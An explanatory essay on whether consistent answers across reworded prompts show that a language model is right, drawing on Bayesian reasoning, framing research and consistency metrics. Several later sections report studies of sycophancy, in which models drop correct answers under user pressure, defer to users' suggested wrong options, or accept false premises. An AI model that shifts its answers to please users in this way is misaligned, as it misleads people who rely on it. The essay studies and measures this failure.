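Confidence can rise and then fall, although the table might suggest that it moves steadily toward its limit. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that was made in either Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element points to the right country 70 percent of the time. But 1 percent of pots come from makers who added the element to their clay, and those pots test positive for Britain 90 percent of the time, wherever they were made.

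The first few positive tests make a British origin more likely, and after five in a row its probability is about 95 percent. But an ordinary British pot should fail the test now and then, so a long run with no failures suggests that this is one of the rare pots for which the test is useless. The probability then falls back toward 50 percent, and after twenty positive tests it is about 62 percent.

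Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. They assume a 1 percent chance that a line-up is so badly run that 90 percent of witnesses will pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Under that assumption, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

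The settled-answer model behaves like this when unsettled answers are more accurate than settled ones. Suppose a language model has settled answers to half the questions, 60 percent of them correct, and gets each framing of the other half right 90 percent of the time. The probability that a unanimous answer is true is 0.75 after one framing, 0.77 after two, 0.75 again after five and 0.64 after twenty. This could happen if the settled answers included many popular misconceptions, while the model worked out the others, usually correctly. In the long run, agreement raises confidence above its starting point only if settled answers are more accurate than unsettled ones (a is greater than q). That seems likely for most factual questions, but it is an assumption about the model and the subject that rewording cannot test.

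#### Questions with many possible answers

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, as with the stranger guessing a birthday. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on evidence in court, gives the example of two witnesses who tell the same unusual story. One such witness may arouse suspicion, but two witnesses lying independently would be very unlikely to invent the same strange details. The court should therefore consider their testimonies together, and the combined evidence may be stronger than the sum of what each adds alone.

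The settled-answer model shows the same effect for birthdays. Suppose c and a are still 0.7 and 0.9, but the language model picks one of 365 days at random when it has no settled answer. After one framing, the date has a 63 percent chance of being right. If a second framing gives the same date, the chance rises to 90 percent, because random guesses almost never match. A third framing adds almost nothing. Agreement raises the probability much faster here than with two options, but only up to the same ceiling. That ceiling can vary a lot between language models. If 32 matching replies are enough to identify a settled answer, it is about 0.91 for dates of birth from GPT-4 and 0.05 for those from Falcon-7B, based on Jacomy and Borra's results.

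The model makes two other simplifications. It treats every answer as either settled or unsettled, but a language model might answer "Rome" under nineteen framings in twenty. Such an answer looks settled over five framings, so it matters how often nearly settled answers are right. The model also treats framings as independent, but real framings resemble one another, so even an unsettled answer will repeat more often than separate coin tosses would. Both complications make five matching answers weaker evidence that an answer is settled, but neither removes the ceiling.

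### Counting effective votes

Statisticians also describe the shortfall by asking how many independent sources would carry as much information as a given number of correlated ones. Suppose someone scores each of k answers as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then averages the scores. If one score has variance v, the average of k independent scores has variance v/k, so the average varies less as k grows.

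Now suppose that every pair of scores has a correlation of r. The variance of the average becomes v[1 + (k−1)r]/k. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance of m independent scores, and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / [1 + (k−1)r]

If r is 0, m equals k, and if r is 1, m is 1 however many votes there are. Between those values, m approaches 1/r as k grows, so with a correlation of 0.5 it always stays below 2. Five votes then count as 1.7 independent votes, and thirty count as 1.9.

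*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys whose respondents come in groups of similar people. The paper applies it to teams of language models, including teams of copies of one model. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered hard multiple-choice questions separately, but their answers were so similar that the limit was about 1.1 votes.

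On difficult arithmetic problems without multiple-choice options, the same model's answers varied more, and the number of effectively different answers kept growing with the size of the team. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether the answers were right or wrong, they again found a fixed limit. Larger teams produced more varied wrong answers without a matching gain in independent evidence about the right one.

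It may seem odd that separate samples from one model are correlated at all, since none of them can see the others. The same two researchers explain this in a later paper. For one particular question, the samples really are independent draws from the same probabilities. But the model is nearly always right about some questions and nearly always wrong about others, so across a whole set of questions the samples succeed and fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the resulting correlation as

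r = variance of pₖ / [p(1 − p)]

where pₖ is the chance that the model answers question k correctly and p is the average of these chances. This is the correlation that matters to a user, who has one question and does not know whether it is one of the easy ones.

The formula also works for the settled-answer model. In the first example, the chance of a correct answer is 1 for 63 percent of questions, 0 for 7 percent and 0.5 for the remaining 30 percent. The average is 0.78 and the variance 0.097, so r is about 0.56. Five framings therefore count as about 1.5 independent votes, and infinitely many would count as about 1.8.

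In their experiments, Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled 13 models up to 30 times per question, without changing the wording. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3 percent of the time on average, and at least one of 30 samples was right 54.4 percent of the time. Yet taking the most common of the 30 answers gained almost nothing over a single sample. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, a bigger vote only makes the error more certain. (The researchers had asked for the answer before any reasoning, which kept accuracy low.)

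They found much the same for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors shared by all of a model's samples made up about 87 percent of the total squared error. Averaging the samples reduced the estimates' distance from the truth, measured in powers of ten, by only about 6 percent.

The effective number of votes measures how much information there is, not whether it favors the correct answer. When settled answers are correct 40 percent of the time, five framings still count as about 1.3 votes, but each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. The formula describes the variance of an average, so its result is only a rough guide to the probability that a unanimous answer is true.

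### When one source can be better than two

The discussion so far suggests that a user should prefer an answer from a different source to another answer from the same one. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showing that two positive results from one instrument sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than two from separate instruments.

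Their model assumes that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive result with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hypothesis starts at 50 percent, an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive result 20 percent of the time. One positive result raises the hypothesis to 69 percent. A second positive result raises it to 84 percent if it comes from a separate instrument, and to 88 percent if it comes from the same one.

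This is because repetition also tests the instrument. A randomiser would give two positive results in a row only 4 percent of the time, so a second positive result makes it much more likely that the instrument is reliable, and a reliable instrument is never wrong. With a separate instrument, the user has to establish reliability from scratch. In this model, a second positive result adds more probability when it comes from the same instrument whenever the chance that the instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomiser gives a negative result, is more than one half. Here the product is 0.64.

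François Claveau objected in 2013 that faulty instruments rarely give a new random result each time they are used. A broken scale is more likely to be stuck, or to be wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose that an unreliable instrument has a 20 percent chance of being stuck on "positive" and is otherwise stuck on "negative". The first positive result still raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69 percent, and a positive result from a second instrument still raises it to 84 percent. But a second positive result from the same instrument now adds nothing, because a stuck instrument would give the same result again anyway.

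| Evidence | If unreliable sources are random | If unreliable sources are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 69% | 69% |
| Two from the same source | 88% | 69% |
| Two from independent sources | 84% | 84% |

Claveau found that, with stuck instruments, two fully independent sources always gave more confirmation than a single source. But his model produced new exceptions for partly independent sources, where a small increase in independence sometimes slightly reduced confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces these exceptions to the way Claveau measured partial independence, which implies negative probabilities for some inputs. Landes replaces it with a measure that varies linearly from full dependence to full independence, and the new exceptions disappear. The exceptions Bovens and Hartmann found remain,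 and Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis.

Another exception comes from testing different consequences of a hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier give an example with a source that has a 75 percent chance of being reliable and may otherwise be stuck. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent. Each consequence has a 33 percent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 79 percent. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 79 percent if the report is on the same consequence, but lowers it to 67 percent if the report is on a different one.

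The second positive report counts against the hypothesis because it makes it more likely that the source is stuck on "positive". The probability of this rises from 8 percent at the start to 39 percent after the first report and 67 percent after the second, since both consequences hold only about one time in nine even if the hypothesis is true. A user would be right to suspect something similar of a language model that said yes to one unlikely claim after another. Landes's objection doesn't affect this example, which involves no partial independence.

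Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In the worst version of their model, a slight increase in variety does not help in more than a quarter of the possible combinations of inputs. They warn against reading this fraction as a probability, because some combinations may be much more common in practice than others.

Barbara Osimani and Landes think that even the best sources make mistakes, and that bias rarely determines a source's results completely. A drug company's study, for example, may be more likely to favour the drug without being certain to. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they find exceptions in this case too, but for a different reason. Repeated positive results help in Bovens and Hartmann's model by suggesting that the source is reliable. In Osimani and Landes's model, such results suggest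 that the source is biased, which helps if the biased source is better at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

Suppose an unbiased study approves 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of useless ones, for a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased study approved every effective drug and 6 percent of useless ones, its ratio would be almost 17, and repeating the same kind of study would be slightly better than switching. If the biased study instead approved 40 percent of useless drugs, switching would be better. The second case seems much closer to what people usually mean by bias, so this exception probably matters less in practice than the one for randomisers.

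Language models can be unreliable in all of these ways. A model that gives Rome and New York nearly equal probabilities is close to a randomiser when sampled, and asking it again is a good way to detect this. A model that has learned a falsehood is stuck. One that tends to agree with the asker is biased but not completely stuck. The settled-answer model combines the first two kinds of unreliability, and its ceiling comes entirely from learned falsehoods. If every settled answer were correct, five matching framings in the first example would raise the probability of truth from 85 to 99 percent, and more matching framings would bring it arbitrarily close to 100.

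Whether to ask the same source again or a different one therefore depends on which kind of failure the user thinks is more likely. In the instrument example, someone who has no idea might give equal weight to random and stuck failures. A second positive result would then raise the probability of the hypothesis to about 76 percent if it came from the same source, or about 84 percent if it came from a new one. The higher figure assumes that the new source fails independently of the first, which may not be true if it is another language model.

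## When a change of framing should change the answer

The calculations so far assumed equivalent framings. Many of the rewordings that people actually try are not equivalent, and with those a model can go wrong by keeping its answer. Before a user counts agreement as support, they have to decide whether the correct answer ought to be the same each time. Three questions help:

- Do the framings ask the same question?
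- Do they convey the same relevant information?
- Do they set the same standard for an answer?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the framings are equivalent. The standard is, strictly speaking, part of what someone is asking, but it is worth checking separately because people often leave it unstated.

### Questions that only look alike

The answer to "Which city is farther north, Rome or New York?" is "New York" if the asker means Rome, Georgia, which lies at about 34 degrees north, rather than Rome, Italy. A user who has just mentioned living near Atlanta may well mean the city in Georgia. That remark changes the question's most likely meaning, even though the wording stays the same. A model that still answers "Rome" may be stable only because it failed to take the remark into account. A careful reply would specify which Rome it refers to, so that the user can see whether two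 different answers conflict.

A "why" question usually leaves a comparison unstated. Philosophers call the unstated alternatives a contrast class. Someone who asks why Rome has mild winters may want to know why they are milder than New York's, and a good answer would mention the Mediterranean and the prevailing winds. Someone else may want to know why they are cooler than Singapore's, and a good answer would be Rome's latitude. Both explanations are correct, so counting them as a disagreement would be a mistake.

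A question can also take something false for granted, as in "Why is New York farther north than Rome?" The right reply corrects the assumption instead of explaining it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested how well Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, does this. It presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for between one and four.

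This result comes from only one small model, but it shows that the usual check can miss an inconsistency. A user who asks for a fact in five direct ways may get five correct answers, then ask a different kind of question and get a reply that assumes the opposite. The two kinds of question call for different replies, but those replies should agree on the fact.

The correct answer can also depend on who is asking. "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" should get a "yes" for most healthy adults, but generally a "no" for someone with a stomach ulcer. The purpose of a question may change how precise the answer must be. Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north, so a traveller who asks whether it lies at 42 can be told "yes", but a surveyor should be told "no" because a tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres.

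### A positive test in two clinics

New evidence can change the correct answer even when everything else in the prompt stays the same. Suppose a medical test detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and gives a positive result to 9 percent of people without it. A user asks how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the disease. The answer depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The disease might affect 1 percent of people in routine screening and 10 percent of patients with symptoms.

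| For every 1,000 people tested | Routine screening | Patients with symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10 | 100 |
| Have it and test positive | 9 | 90 |
| Do not have it but test positive | 89 | 81 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 9% | 53% |

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90/0.09, or 10, in both clinics. A positive result therefore raises the odds of disease from 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99 in routine screening, and from 1 to 9 up to 10 to 9 among patients with symptoms. This assumes that the test has the same error rates in both groups, which is not always true in medicine. A model that gives the same answer for both clinics is stable, but it is wrong about the second if that answer is "about 9 percent" and wrong about both if it is "90 percent."

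A user could test the model here by writing "10 in 1,000" for "1 percent" or by giving the two error rates in the opposite order, neither of which should change the answer. The user could also change 1 percent to 10 percent, which should raise the answer from 9 percent to 53 percent.

The second change can rule out an explanation that rewording cannot. Many textbooks include this problem with a prevalence of 1 percent, so a model might repeat a familiar figure without calculating anything. A memorised 9 percent would stay the same, and be correct, under every equivalent framing, but it would not become 53 percent when the prevalence changes. By Schupbach's conditions, an answer that changes to the correct new value supports the claim that the model uses the numbers, which no number of identical answers could do.

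The opposite fault is to change an answer because of something irrelevant. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models to judge true statements, such as one that places the city of Surat in India. They then asked again after inserting 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The inserted statements had no bearing on the original ones, but in the worst case the models withdrew 36.3 percent of their earlier correct judgments.

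Statements about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, led to far fewer withdrawals than statements about invented places. This weakens the defense that a prompt full of invented places suggests a game with its own rules, since well-known fictional places would suggest a game at least as strongly. Dies and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom a rational set of beliefs survives small, justified changes in the evidence. The word "justified" matters because beliefs should not survive every change.

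### What a choice of words gives away

Two framings that contain the same facts but describe them differently are harder to judge. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports their mortality framing, in which 10 of 100 people who have surgery die in the period around the operation, 32 within a year and 66 within five years. For radiation the numbers are 0, 23 and 78. The survival framing presents the same outcomes as the number of people still alive, which is 90, 68 and 34 after surgery and 100, 77 and 22 after radiation.

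People choose surgery more often when its outcomes are described in terms of survival. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, treat as robust the general pattern that people judge a treatment more favourably when they read how many survive than when they read how many die. Psychologists call this a framing effect and have usually considered it irrational. *Constructive Decision Theory* offers the simple explanation that people do not necessarily connect "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die", however obvious the link looks.

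Framing can also affect a listener's answer without the listener making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the two descriptions are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. This means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker picked. For example, speakers are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase learns the current water level and can guess that the glass was once full.

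In a common example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". According to Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), the traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. The alternative is that "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes this as information about a reference point.

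Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop writes "75% lean" on 80 percent of packets that are leaner than the local average and on 40 percent of the others. The label has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a shopper who knows nothing about local beef should raise the probability that the packet is leaner than average from 50 to 67 percent. A shopper who already knows the local average learns nothing from the choice of words and should treat "75% lean" and "25% fat" alike.

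In 2022 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that some framing effects are rational even without such hints. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can see the same act as murdering his daughter or as following the will of Artemis. Each description brings out real reasons, and Agamemnon may rank the act differently under each while knowing that it is one act. Many commentators replied:

- Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds the case unconvincing and objects that experimenters assume their framings are equivalent when they sometimes are not. In the best-known experiment, "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200.
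- Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, agrees that framing effects can be rational but for a different reason. A framing can work as implicit testimony, and a rational listener takes testimony into account.
- *Even simple framing effects are rational* (2022) argues that Bermúdez concentrates on individuals in complex situations and neglects ordinary conversation, where listeners reasonably infer what a speaker means.
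- Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that rational framing effects may be more widespread than Bermúdez assumes, even in the classic experiments.
- Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that preferences need to stay the same across descriptions only if a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. They doubt that this is so.

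Most of this dispute doesn't apply to a question like the one about Rome. The city has one latitude, and no description of it gives a reason to answer with a different one. Hints in the wording could still matter, because they are evidence. The dispute is more serious for advice. If neither surgery nor radiation is better for a patient who cares about both the next year and the next five, there may be no single correct recommendation, and giving the same one under every framing could hide how close the choice is.

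Most people who prompt a language model are not testing it, so their wording often carries hints that the model may be right to use. A user who writes two versions of a question as a test knows that the difference in wording means nothing. The model receives only one prompt at a time, so it cannot distinguish the test from ordinary use. Its answer to each version could therefore be reasonable, and the user would still be right not to trust the difference between the answers, since it came from the user's own choice of words.

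A model that changes its answer may not have inferred anything from the new wording. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) describes a test in which the model Muse Glimmer chose between two flights. Inserting "only" before the price of one flight raised the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, as if the model had taken the word as a hint. But across 1,024 versions of the question, the same insertion raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. If the model were inferring something from "only", the probability should move mostly in one direction. For two Gemma models, the insertion lowered the probability in nearly every version, so their response was consistent, though not necessarily sensible.

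*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) can be used to check whether a model uses wording as a substitute for missing facts. The models chose between a safe option and a gamble, and picked the safe option more often when the text described it in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. They could also open as many as four of seven cards containing further information. If the wording mattered only as a hint about unknown details, supplying those details should have removed most of its effect.

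The effect shrank in most models, but it fell within the 10 percentage points that the study treated as negligible in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The shrinkage is also hard to interpret, because most of the added details counted against the gamble and could have brought the choices under the two framings closer together. The study left out models that reason before answering, and it cites other work in which such models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

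### How far a user's opinion should move an answer

A user's opinion can be evidence, so changing an answer toward the user's view is sometimes justified. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user without reason, which includes giving their opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

Suppose a model has good reason to assign a 90 percent probability to Rome being farther north than New York, and a user says the opposite. If people who volunteer such opinions are right 60 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of New York, and the probability for Rome should fall to about 86 percent. The model should still answer "Rome". If the user makes maps for a living and is right 99 percent of the time, the probability for Rome should fall to about 8 percent, and the model should change its answer. If the user only asks "Are you sure?", and asks it after every reply, the question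 provides no evidence about this answer, and the probability should stay at 90 percent.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examined whether models make such distinctions. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the prompt attributed the claim to a credible source than when it came from the user, and more often still as the stated accuracy of the source rose. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the reply made little difference. This suggests that the models adopted the user's claim more because they treated it as information, often giving it too much weight, than because they were trying to please.

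In a further comparison, half the claims were correct answers to questions the model had initially got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21 percent of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the same claims, Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent of them and Opus 5 adopted 27 percent. Opus 5 therefore kept many wrong answers even after a trustworthy source had corrected them. A test that adds opinions to a question and rewards unchanged answers would reward Opus 5 for keeping them.

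*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to pressure and openness to evidence separately. If the model answers correctly, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure; if it answers wrongly, it receives a note with relevant evidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 percent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones when given the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1 percent and corrected 53.7 percent. A model can therefore combine some resistance to pressure with some openness to evidence, although Ma and colleagues found that training a model for one often damages the other.

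They also presented the content of the note as the user's own opinion, beginning with "I think". Corrections became less frequent in all four models, falling from 53.7 to 40.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. This is not clearly a fault, because a reference note is usually better evidence than a stranger's opinion, even if the two contain the same words. It would be a fault if the content included an argument the model could check, such as the steps of a calculation, because such an argument is equally good whoever supplies it.

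#### Comparing answers with Bayes' rule

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a model's answer should move when it is given evidence. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it did not. If the model gives the outcome a probability of 50 percent, and the evidence 60 percent with the outcome and 30 percent without it, the evidence should raise its probability for the outcome to 67 percent. This standard needs no answer key, so it also works for moral judgments and forecasts.

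Atwell and colleagues then added the opinion that the outcome will occur, attributing it either to a named third person or to the user. If neither is an expert, there is no obvious reason to give the user's opinion more weight. Llama 3.2 3B still moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the third person's. The difference was 0.62 in log-odds, which nearly doubles the odds. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was about 0.07, which raises the odds by 7 to 8 percent.

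Sycophancy did not always move answers further from the Bayesian standard. In the case where the answer should be 67 percent, a user's agreement increases the error if it moves the model from 75 to 85 percent, but reduces it, only by luck, if it moves the model from 55 to 65. This matters because *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested adjusted their probabilities too little in response to evidence, although larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

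The Bayesian standard in *BASIL*, however, accounts for the evidence but not for anyone's opinion, so giving even a little weight to a sensible user's view counts as an error. Comparing the effect of the user's opinion with that of a third person's avoids this problem and seems the better measure of sycophancy.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to remove the difficulty by using only prompts in which the user offers an opinion and no new evidence. For each of 349 claims, they wrote roughly 32 prompts in which the user's attitude ranged from doubtful to convinced. They then had other models estimate how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's. A score of zero means the user's attitude makes no difference to the reply, and a score of 20 means the reply's log-odds move a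 fifth as far as the user's.

Among leading models in August 2026, conversational scores ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. If a user who had seemed 20 percent sure of a claim now seemed 80 percent sure, a reply that had expressed 50 percent confidence would rise to about 68 percent with a score of 28, but stay below 51 percent with a score of 1.

When users gave a model a task instead of asking about the claim, every model scored higher, and the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. Some deference is appropriate, since a person preparing for a debate may want arguments for one side whether or not that side is right. Botas and colleagues therefore count only tasks in which the truth clearly matters, such as a doctor asking for a discharge report that assumes a patient's symptoms are harmless. They also acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid views could score well.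 The comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 illustrates this problem.

Sycophancy can also make a user's own rewording test misleading. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), consider a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples chosen on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The user becomes more confident with each example but learns nothing new about the world. Similarly, if a person suspects that New York is farther north and hints at this in all five framings, the model may answer "New York" each time only because of the hint. It is safer to hint at one answer in some framings, the other answer in others, and neither in at least one.

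### Leading questions in FramingQA

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, did this systematically. Their benchmark turns 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics into almost 55,000 questions. Some questions name the correct option, as in "Is this a courts question?", and others name a wrong one. Some also give a reason to choose the option they name. The nine models tested, all open and none larger than 70 billion weights, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

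On multiple-choice questions that didn't suggest an answer, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time. Accuracy was 70 to 90 percent when the user suggested the correct option and 48 to 62 percent when the user suggested a wrong one. A model that always agreed would score perfectly whenever the user was right, so the gain is not a sign of better judgment. When the user suggested an option without giving a reason, Mistral 7B scored 88 percent if the option was correct and 28 percent if it was wrong. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67 and 61 percent.

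An ordinary user's guess might deserve a little weight, so a small gap would be defensible. Mistral 7B's gap of 60 points is a fault. It would be justified only if users' guesses were very good evidence, and users who could guess that well would have little reason to ask the model.

The strictest score gives credit for a case only if the model answers every version correctly. In multiple choice, with about 33 versions per case, the models did this for 1.4 to 35.2 percent of cases. With about 63 yes-or-no questions per case, no model did it for any case. This zero partly reflects the number of questions, since even a model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 63 correctly in only about one case in 25. The models here were right 52 to 61 percent of the time, not far above chance.

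Some of the yes-or-no questions also fail the equivalence test. In one case, a user wants to bring a small claim against a store chain whose local branch has closed. The correct label is "courts", so the benchmark's answer to "Is this a consumer question?" is "no". But the benchmark defines "consumer" to include small claims about the quality of service. The multiple-choice task is to pick the label that fits best, while the yes-or-no question could mean only whether a label fits at all, and a thoughtful person might say yes to both "consumer" and "courts".

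Another version asks whether this is a courts question on the grounds that the user is dissatisfied with the store. The case is a courts question, but the expected answer is "no" because those are the wrong grounds. A model that says "yes" may have read the sentence differently. The multiple-choice results are therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the zeros.

The robot tasks raise a similar doubt. In one, the neutral instruction is to put a candle and some other objects on a living-room table. The misleading versions add that the purpose is to clear the table, though putting objects on it does the opposite. In a simulator, the robot completed an average of 56 percent of its tasks under neutral instructions and 49 percent under the most elaborate misleading ones. Kim and colleagues count the drop as a framing effect, but a stated purpose is relevant information, and a good assistant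 would stop and ask if an instruction contradicted the purpose given for it.

### Different facts for different people in ConsistencyAI

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating the request as if from 100 invented people with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. A program then scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3. The topic with the lowest average was the job market, at 0.79, and the highest was the leaders of the G7 countries, at 0.90.

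Banyas and colleagues reasonably worry that models could give different groups different pictures of the world. But a request for five facts about the job market has thousands of correct answers. A 25-year-old nurse and a 60-year-old carpenter may well want different ones, so who is asking is relevant information, and two lists can differ completely without either containing an error. A request for the national leaders of the G7 countries leaves much less room for choice, because there are only seven. The researchers also kept each model's default temperature, so some of the differences would probably have appeared if the same person had asked twice.

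In their examples, Gemma 3 4B's answers differ in several ways. The model told one person that older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, and told another that it had fallen sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and was recovering. The researchers treat these answers as contradictory. A steady rise does conflict with a sharp fall over the same years, but the model did not specify any years. It told a third person that workers aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of American jobs. That is false, but repeating it to all 100 people would not have lowered the score.

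One could test whether a model tells different groups different things about the world by having each invented person ask it the same question with a single correct answer, such as whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The person's age and job would be irrelevant, so even one different answer would be a fault.

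## How stability is measured, and how well it predicts correct answers

ConsistencyAI reduced 100 replies to one similarity score, and other researchers have their own ways of doing the same. What such a number means depends on how they calculate it. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in five equivalent framings, with these invented results:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
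| Farther north, Rome or New York? | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Capital of Australia? | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
| Capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa |
| Capital of Brazil? | Rio de Janeiro | São Paulo | Rio de Janeiro | Brasília | Salvador | Brasília |

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two of a question's answers, picked at random, match. Five answers make ten pairs. For Canada, the three Ottawas make three matching pairs and the two Torontos make one, so agreement is 4/10. A simpler score is the share of the commonest answer, which is 3/5 for Canada. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

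H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers with a given meaning, and the sum is over all meanings. H is zero if every answer means the same thing. With five answers, its maximum is 2.32 bits, when all five have different meanings.

Other scores need an answer key. Average accuracy counts every answer separately. A strict score gives credit for a question only if the model is right under every framing, and a lenient score gives credit if the model is right under at least one.

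| Score | Rome | Australia | Canada | Brazil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Share of commonest answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Average accuracy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Right under every framing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right under at least one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

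Anyone can calculate the top three rows without knowing geography. But those rows are identical for Rome and Australia, so no cut-off on any of them will separate the right answer from the wrong one. The bottom three rows do separate them, but calculating those rows requires knowing the correct answers, and a user who knew them wouldn't need to test the model.

Small choices in the calculation also affect the measured agreement. Jacomy and Borra's index allows both random picks to land on the same reply, which raises agreement for Canada from 0.40 to 0.52. Comparing grades instead of answers can make a bigger difference. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues grade each reply to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then measure how far the grades agree. Graded this way, four of the replies about Brazil are incorrect and one is correct, so the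 most common grade has a share of 0.80, while the most common answer has a share of 0.40. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they found that Llama 3 8B's most common grade covered 91.7 percent of its replies on average, but its most common numerical answer covered 60.0 percent.

### Meanings instead of words

Real replies are often whole sentences rather than bare city names, and a program that matches text would count "Rome" and "It's Rome" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured the spread over meanings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for example, does this by sampling five replies to a single prompt and using a second model to check whether each reply implies the others. Replies that imply each other go into the same group, and the formula is then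 applied to the group sizes. A reply that adds a detail may end up in a group of its own, because the shorter replies do not imply the detail.

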